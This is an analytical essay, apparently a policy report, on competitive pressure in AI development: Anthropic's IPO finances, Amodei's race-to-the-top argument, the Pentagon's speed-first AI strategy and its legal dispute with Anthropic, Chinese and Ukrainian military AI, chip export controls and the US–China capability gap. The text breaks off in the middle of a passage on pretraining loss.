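On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share, above its proposed range. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an IPO's initial sale. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for members of the public, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

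At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. Investors valued the company at about 22 times that, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to grow for years. Its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the same rate. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, roughly a sixth of what it had committed to spend.

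These obligations make it riskier to fall behind. Customers who use a model over the internet can often switch easily to a better or cheaper one. If many did, Anthropic's revenue would fall but its obligations to data-centre owners would remain. A lower share price would then make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares, leaving less computing power for the next model. Price competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor, and Anthropic also made Fable 5.2 cheaper than its previous model. According to Nolan, price cuts with new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

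The companies have also competed to reach investors first. When Anthropic filed its first papers in June, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought going public first could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large offerings at once. Axios warned at the time that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

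Only part of this pressure is a racing incentive in the strict sense. A company with large debts to its suppliers needs revenue even if it has no rivals. The racing incentive comes from the chance that a rival will take the customers expected to provide that revenue. Managers still have some choice under this pressure. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. How much this requirement would protect a costly safety decision from unhappy shareholders is still largely untested.

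### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's course as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic would show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, and would get developers to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which competitors copy one another's good safety practices to win staff, customers and trust.

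Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, gives the fullest version of the argument. It has five premises:

1. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.
2. So many organisations can build powerful AI that it will arrive even if one careful company abstains.
3. A careful company can develop safety techniques and practices that its competitors will adopt.
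4. Its influence is greater if it is the leading company.
5. The good this influence does is greater than the harm the company does by speeding up the field.

If all five are true, a company that cares about safety should try to stay at the frontier. Amodei states most of them and implies the last when he writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's examples show that it matters how carefully a developer trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong, but they do not show that good choices are enough. If nobody yet knows how to align much more capable systems, even the most careful developer could fail.

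The claim that AI will arrive anyway also appears in arguments about competition between countries. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination. He also doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

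When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media. This is plausible, because AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employers. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, and a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting the expensive parts of it. This kind of pressure should also work best for practices that outsiders can see and customers want. A business has more reason to pay for a model that does not delete its files than for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Askell and colleagues raised this problem of harm to third parties in 2019.

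The claim about leading is the hardest part of the argument, and Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in it. The leading company can do more to pull others upwards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model from Anthropic gives OpenAI and Google a new target, leads investors to put more money into all three, and shows what is possible.

Amodei replies that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a footnote, he adds that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He now thinks AI is advancing so fast that companies need to slow down as well as steer.

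The footnote helps answer the charge of recklessness, but it weakens the case for leading. If a company in second place would have most of the leader's influence, it could avoid some of the acceleration and give up little influence. Suppose leading brings 10 units of influence and following closely brings 8. Leading is then justified only if the extra acceleration does less than 2 units of harm. If following brought only 3 units of influence, leading would be justified up to 7 units of harm. Amodei doesn't estimate the influence or the harm, and nobody has measured either well.

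Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, raises a different objection. In September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals for regulating it would benefit Anthropic. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei could answer that a richer company has more influence. That answer is consistent with his theory, but it would justify almost any profitable decision. The decisions that cost Anthropic money or time are therefore the best evidence for his account, since a company interested only in profit would have had less reason to make them. (Developers' changes to their own safety policies are evidence of the same kind.)

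### Judging AI companies like airlines

In the September report by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests instead judging AI's success as people judge airlines: "On time and haven't had a crash in who knows how long". He says people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

A reliable AI model would finish its work correctly and admit when it cannot. Some measures of this exist, but they count for little in the rankings. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, which measures how readily a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Avoiding such guesses makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, while one coding benchmark makes up 15%. If scores count in proportion to their weights, lowering the hallucination rate by 30 percentage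 points would add 1.5 points to a model's index score, compared with 4.5 points for an equal improvement on the coding benchmark.

Counting AI accidents would require an agreed definition of an accident. Aviation law defines one by deaths, serious injuries and damage to the aircraft, and independent agencies investigate. An AI accident might be an agent that deletes a company's records, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or a model that helps a criminal break into a bank, and people would disagree about how much the developer was at fault in each case. Developers would also have to report accidents that embarrass them.

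The number of accidents means little unless we also know how much the models were used. If one developer's models had 30 serious accidents in 10 billion tasks and another's had 6 in 1 billion, the first developer had five times as many accidents but half the accident rate. For others to compare these rates, developers would have to publish how many tasks their models perform, preferably sorted by risk, since drafting an email is much less risky than operating a power station.

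A clean record would be weak evidence that a system is safe from the worst accidents. Running for 1,000 days without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the daily risk is below about 0.3%. A daily risk of 0.3% would still mean roughly a two-in-three chance of catastrophe within a year. Airlines build up long records by flying the same types of aircraft for decades, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. A safety ranking would therefore also need reports of near misses and demanding pre-release tests by people whose pay does not depend on the result.

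Airlines compete hard on fares and routes without racing to cut maintenance, largely because a regulator can ground any airline's unsafe aircraft. A published accident rate would let customers compare AI developers, but a developer with a poor rate and a popular model could keep offering it unless someone had the power to withdraw it.

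## Speed as a measure of military advantage

The US armed forces judge their progress in AI mostly by speed. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), sent senior leaders a six-page plan for using AI. The plan, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, likewise said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Like the AI Action Plan, the strategy does not define an end point for the race.

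Hegseth wants the department to treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive. Cycle time can mean how long a new system takes to reach the troops, or how long a unit takes to find a target, decide and strike. Buying software faster shortens the second time only if the software speeds up those steps, so evidence for one kind of speed is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### What the January memorandum changes

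Hegseth's memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One would use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Project leaders report every month, and the department's AI office ranks the projects "by speed and impact".

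| Provision | Testing | Cost | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly speed metrics | Managers gain by fielding early; none of the metrics counts failures | Money goes mainly to systems with high use and impact | One leader answers for each project |
| New models in service within 30 days of public release | Evaluators have a month at most | Frequent integration and retraining | Officials must judge every new version afresh |
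| A board that can waive requirements not set by statute | Programmes may skip some tests and certificates | Less delay now, possibly more repairs later | The board takes decisions away from testing and security offices |
| "Any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | A developer's view that a model is not ready for a task no longer limits its use | Some suppliers may refuse to sell | The government alone decides among lawful uses |

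Hegseth justifies all this by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum estimates neither risk, and which is greater depends on the system. Suppose a headquarters would lose 10,000 hours of staff time to an extra month of testing, which would lower the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 1%. The testing is worthwhile only if the fault would do more damage than the loss of a million staff hours. A fault in software for travel claims would hardly ever be that bad, but a fault in targeting software could kill the army's own soldiers, so a single judgement for both is hard to defend.

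The 30-day rule is a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, called it "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building test procedures, according to WashingtonExec (2026). The rule is practical because developers now replace models so often that a year of testing would leave troops with software several generations old. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Sol after a week, so even a department that met the deadline could field a model its maker had already replaced.

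Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" that the new board should deal with. In a speech three days later, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Tillipman objects that the memorandum requires no substitute safeguard when the board waives a rule. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that this makes oversight "a negotiable exception" instead of a baseline.

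But the board cannot waive an act of Congress. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires model assessment teams and cybersecurity frameworks for AI (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). It also created a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

The department has carried out part of the plan. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Air Force Personnel Center announced on 1 September 2026 that ChatGPT and Grok had joined it. The effect on daily work is less clear. One official told DefenseScoop's Brandi Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox or run agents. The main obstacle for this official was the model's poor connection to other software, which a newer model would not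 fix. Vincent's article, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), also shows department staff training sailors to build agents in July 2026.

When Americans for Responsible Innovation published *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, the special recruitment programmes that Hegseth ordered had not publicly appeared. Little is public about the board's waivers, the monthly speed figures or how many contracts now include the "any lawful use" clause, which was due in all new AI contracts by early July. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department has become faster or which tests it gave up.

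### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to a public break between the department and Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

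In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no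 military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that one of its executives had questioned a military use of Claude. He later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned for permission in real time. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the executive had asked about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood, and Amodei had told officials before the designation that the company had no objection.

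Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law in question covered sabotage by adversaries. The judge relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

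On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a broader 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the department could not use models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

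The second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the department's classified work had been moved away from Anthropic, and in October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, in Spanish).

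The best argument for the department comes from Thayer (2026), who argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a system they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic accepted the department could do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat, especially since officials were still negotiating with it on 4 March and later discussed using its Mythos model.

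The dispute also shows a drawback of the 30-day rule. A department that wants every new version of a model within a month has to trust the developer each time, with less time to check, than if it tested one version and kept it for years. This also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Michael himself said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. Keeping several models ready costs more, but it gives any one supplier less power over the department.

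### Chinese military thinking on AI

The Chinese armed forces expect AI to bring about "intelligentised" warfare, a stage after mechanised warfare and "informationised" warfare, which depends on digital networks. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, drew attention to Chinese writers who foresaw a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat would become too fast for people to follow.

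Chinese research teams also advertise speed. In October 2025, Reuters described a system at Xi'an Technological University, built on DeepSeek's model, that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. That would make the system 3,600 times as fast, but it does not show that its assessments were good.

Hegseth's memorandum is mainly about adopting commercial models quickly, while Chinese doctrine is more concerned with war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, communications, commanders and weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use data and AI to find weak points in the American system and strike them. Such a plan depends at least as much on choosing the right targets as on choosing them quickly.

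Chinese experts share many American worries. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles on military AI and found authors concerned about poor data, inadequate testing, enemy interference and systems that commanders could not trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while Hegseth counts two decades of American combat data as an advantage. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which is another reason to be cautious about delegating decisions, although AI might also appeal to leaders who distrust their junior officers.

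These writings are mostly debates among specialists, and China has published no fielding deadline comparable to the American one. The writings are good evidence that China wants military AI, but much weaker evidence that it is willing to skip tests to get it.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, the number and price of weapons have often mattered more than their sophistication. Both sides destroy vehicles worth millions of dollars with small first-person-view drones, which cost around $500 and which a pilot steers through a camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

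AI improves this exchange when it guides a drone over the last stretch to its target, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. At $500 a drone and a success rate of 15%, each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $200 to the price and raises the rate to 75%, each hit costs about $930. The guidance software is simple enough to run on a small chip and has little to do with frontier models.

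A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and a Russian long-range attack drone perhaps $35,000, so a defender that used Patriots against every drone would spend more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has turned to guns and cheap interceptor drones instead.

The lesson has limits. Small drones have short ranges and struggle in bad weather, and neither army has been able to do without artillery and infantry. A war over Taiwan would be fought across at least 130 kilometres of sea. Where the lesson applies, countries that can manufacture in bulk have an advantage, and China makes most of the world's small drones. In August 2023 the United States announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. Factories and supply contracts were the harder problem, and updating language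 models more often would not have solved it.

### Testing the argument for speed

Hegseth's argument depends on three premises: that faster decisions win battles, that rivals will not wait, and that using a system in the field reveals its faults sooner than testing does.

The idea that quick decisions win is older than AI. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop faster leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. This is clearly true of missile defence, where a ship may have less than a minute to stop a missile flying just above the waves. Navies have used automatic guns for this since the 1980s.

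Faster software helps less where something else causes the delay. If a unit needs 10 minutes to choose a target and then waits 50 minutes for an aircraft, software that chooses in one minute shortens the whole process by only 15%. Speed can also multiply mistakes. A staff that approves 20 targets a day and is right 90% of the time makes two mistakes a day. With software that proposes 100 targets a day and is right 80% of the time, it makes 20. An army trying to stop an invasion might accept those mistakes to get 80 correct strikes instead of 18, but an army fighting insurgents in a city could lose the war because of them.

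The second premise is partly right. China is developing military AI and would not stop if the United States tested its systems for longer. But Hegseth also writes that the United States is ahead in integrating AI, and a leader can use part of its lead to check its systems. If the lead were six months, an extra month of testing would leave five. A rival that fields unreliable weapons early may gain nothing. Chinese planners can also read Hegseth's memorandum, which gives them a reason to hurry and so helps make the premise true.

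Ukraine provides the best support for the third premise. Manufacturers there hear from front-line units within days and change radios and software as Russian jamming changes. No test range could reproduce those conditions. This works because the drones are cheap, the army uses them constantly, and a failure usually means losing one drone.

Few military systems meet all those conditions. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses. If GenAI.mil handled 100,000 requests a day, the fault would appear about ten times on the first day, and someone could report it. In a weapon fired 50 times a year, it would appear about once in 200 years, and the first occurrence might kill people. Field use also reveals little about weaknesses that an enemy has found and is saving for a war. The premise therefore supports early release of office software and cheap drones, but not of the rarely used, dangerous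 systems for which testing matters most.

### Human judgement and responsibility

Critics worry that people will stop exercising judgement when machines determine how fast they must decide. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew was formally in charge, but had only seconds to decide and little information with which to question the classification.

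The main American safeguard is the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego says the directive also ensures that weapons work as intended within geographical limits and that operators can stop them.

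These rules are department policy, so they are easier to change than a statute. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. One reason to revise the rules regularly is that they concentrate on weapons and leave out much of the software that now shapes an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a program that only recommends targets could face the same scrutiny as a drone that fires at them.

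International rules are looser. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members, including China, to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States has not joined it but reviews weapons under its own policy. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that cannot be stopped once started and can learn on their own. Hardly any planned weapon would meet that definition. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

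Speed could also cause escalation. One side's software might interpret a drone's turn towards the border as an attack and jam it, and the other side's software might interpret the jamming as the start of a war, before any leader knew of the incident. Supporters of military AI reply that faster analysis can give leaders more time. If a warning comes ten minutes before impact and software cuts the analysis from six minutes to one, leaders have nine minutes to decide instead of four. The extra time helps only if they use it to think rather than to strike back sooner. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a similar limit for conventional weapons.

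The last objection is that nobody may be clearly to blame for a wrongful attack. Suppose a model mistakes a school for a headquarters and an operator approves the strike after 20 seconds. The developer trained the model, the board waived a test, a commander demanded more targets, and the operator trusted the model's identification. The law of war makes commanders responsible for unlawful attacks they order, and for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. But it is hard to establish what a commander should have known about a model that its developer cannot fully explain.

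Under "any lawful use" terms, a developer can no longer forbid a lawful use, so the government has less excuse for blaming the developer when that use goes wrong. To hold particular officials responsible, investigators would still need records of which version of the model was running, which tests the board had waived and how long the operator had to decide.

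## What a lead in AI is worth

A lead in AI can serve as a temporary edge, a reserve of time or a decisive strategic advantage. A temporary edge is what the leading firm has in any industry. Until its rivals catch up, a country with better models can sell services they cannot offer and find software flaws they cannot. Some gains outlast the lead, such as a hidden way into a rival's networks. The leader can also use part of its lead as a reserve of time, pausing to test and align its models while staying ahead. A decisive strategic advantage ends the competition, because rivals can no longer resist or catch up.

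A country with a six-month lead in AI can use that time to press for dominance or to work on safety, but any month it uses for one is unavailable for the other. Its lead shrinks with each month it uses for safety, and it has no lead left if it uses all six that way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for advantages sufficient to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, who examined the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, observes that supporters of racing usually use milder terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* popularised the case for racing, writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei of "robust military superiority". Mateusz thinks these phrases mean much the same as Bostrom's term.

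A country can be far stronger than its opponent and still fail to achieve its aims, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The United States was also the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe during those years. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its leaders did not want another world war.

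### The case for racing

The argument for racing at almost any price has five premises, given here in their American form:

1. The first country to build sufficiently advanced AI wins an enormous prize.
2. A lead lasts long enough to secure that prize.
3. China will race whatever the United States does.
4. The United States can win.
5. Losing would be worse than the accidents that haste makes more likely.

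Mateusz points out that the first premise also depends on the assumption that American dominance would be good. People outside the United States have obvious reasons to question it, and so do Americans who worry about who would control the AI.

Weaker claims about what a lead in AI is worth support less drastic policies. For example, if a lead brings only a temporary advantage, it may justify subsidies, building power stations and restricting exports, but hardly a substantial risk of catastrophe.

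### The prize and nuclear deterrence

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel laureate in any field. Such a population could speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of technological progress will probably happen within a decade if AI keeps growing without an agreement to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal about ten years of progress at the old pace.

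A ten-year lead is a large military advantage, but the other side would still have nuclear weapons. To neutralize them, AI would have to find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile launchers, stop the missiles in flight, or disable the systems that order a launch. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts who fear that AI could do the first two. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so a cyberattack could not easily disrupt them.

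The defence would have to be extremely reliable. If 100 warheads survived a first strike and the defence stopped 95% of them, five would still arrive. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, it would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.9%, assuming that failures were independent. The sensors and interceptors would also normally take years to build, and the other side could add warheads and decoys in the meantime. A lead of a few months would be enough only if AI also made manufacturing much faster, or if it found a quicker method that nobody has thought of.

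Rendall and colleagues take this last possibility seriously. They liken people speculating about a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it doesn't justify choosing a policy that works only if there is one. Mistaken fear of such an advantage could also be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may be quick to fire in a crisis.

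### How knowledge leaks

Arbel and Tokson's main objection to the second premise is that AI knowledge is "leaky". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

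DeepSeek took four months to produce R1, a model comparable to o1, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had worked on o1 for longer than that, and it announced a successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. The example shows how quickly a follower can reproduce one advance once it knows which approach to pursue, but DeepSeek may have been further behind in other areas.

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that developers could base a statistical test for distillation on the mannerisms a copy shares with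 the original model. Such a test would help to prove copying only after it had happened.

A developer that learns from a better model's outputs can narrow the gap, but it cannot take the lead by that method alone because the better model has to exist first. Published research can help a follower take the lead, as OpenAI showed by overtaking Google. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would close the gap at once. Arbel and Tokson think that private companies' data centres are easier targets for spies than secret nuclear laboratories were.

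Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn on the job. AI models are easier to copy, but developers train and run them on chips that are among the hardest products to make. Whether a lead in AI lasts therefore depends partly on whether ideas or chips are scarcer.

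### Chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which are hard to copy, to make its lead in AI last. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to comply. Developers found ways to train models despite the slower links, and the government closed the loophole in 2023.

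Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, including roughly 10,000 H100s that must have been smuggled or obtained through companies abroad. The figures came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek had not confirmed them. Amodei did not take them as proof that export controls had failed, because smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips, but a million would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide.

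Chip controls appeal to people worried about racing because a country that stays ahead by slowing its rival has more time for caution than one that stays ahead by speeding up. Nvidia objects that each chip it cannot sell in China creates a customer for Huawei. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If that period comes later, the controls will have given China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make them useless.

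Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate with fewer chips. The small gap in model quality, despite American companies' roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power, supports their argument. But chips may become more important if AI systems do more of the research, because a company with more chips could run more of these systems. The sevenfold advantage in computing power would then also be an advantage in research staff.

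Washington has not put winning above all else in applying the controls. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip suited to running models, then reversed the decision that summer. It later permitted sales of the H200 too. Rendall and colleagues see such loosening as evidence that the United States has not consistently been racing.

### The gap between the United States and China

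Researchers usually estimate the gap by comparing scores on capability tests. They take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. The scores below are from Epoch AI's capabilities index and are rounded to whole points.

| American model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155 |
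| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 159 |

If a Chinese developer had released a model on 1 April 2026 that scored 153, the gap would have been about four and a half months, counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. If the model had scored 150, the gap would have been almost eight months. A difference of three points, not much more than the margin of error on many of these scores, changes the estimated gap by more than three months.

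In January 2026 the same institute estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Other estimates from early 2026 also put the gap at several months or more.

These figures cover only released models. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger ones that they use internally, so the real gap between the best systems may be wider if Chinese developers release their best models sooner. The choice of tests can also make a follower look closer than it is. When Artificial Analysis revised its tests in October, the measured gap widened between the best model and open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones.

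The gap in months and the gap in capability can move in opposite directions. From August 2025 to March 2026, the best score rose by about 1.2 points a month. From then until Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, it rose by about 1.9 points a month. A follower that stayed seven months behind would have trailed by eight to nine points at the earlier pace and about thirteen at the later one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

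Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think a lead could last. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, arguing that technologies normally bring diminishing returns, that models improve only in proportion to the logarithm of the resources put into them, and that hardware and electricity would eventually limit progress. They also expected rivals to catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. Two new data sets allowed a partial test in November.

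One came from OpenAI. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The usual measure of success is the loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all *N* tokens

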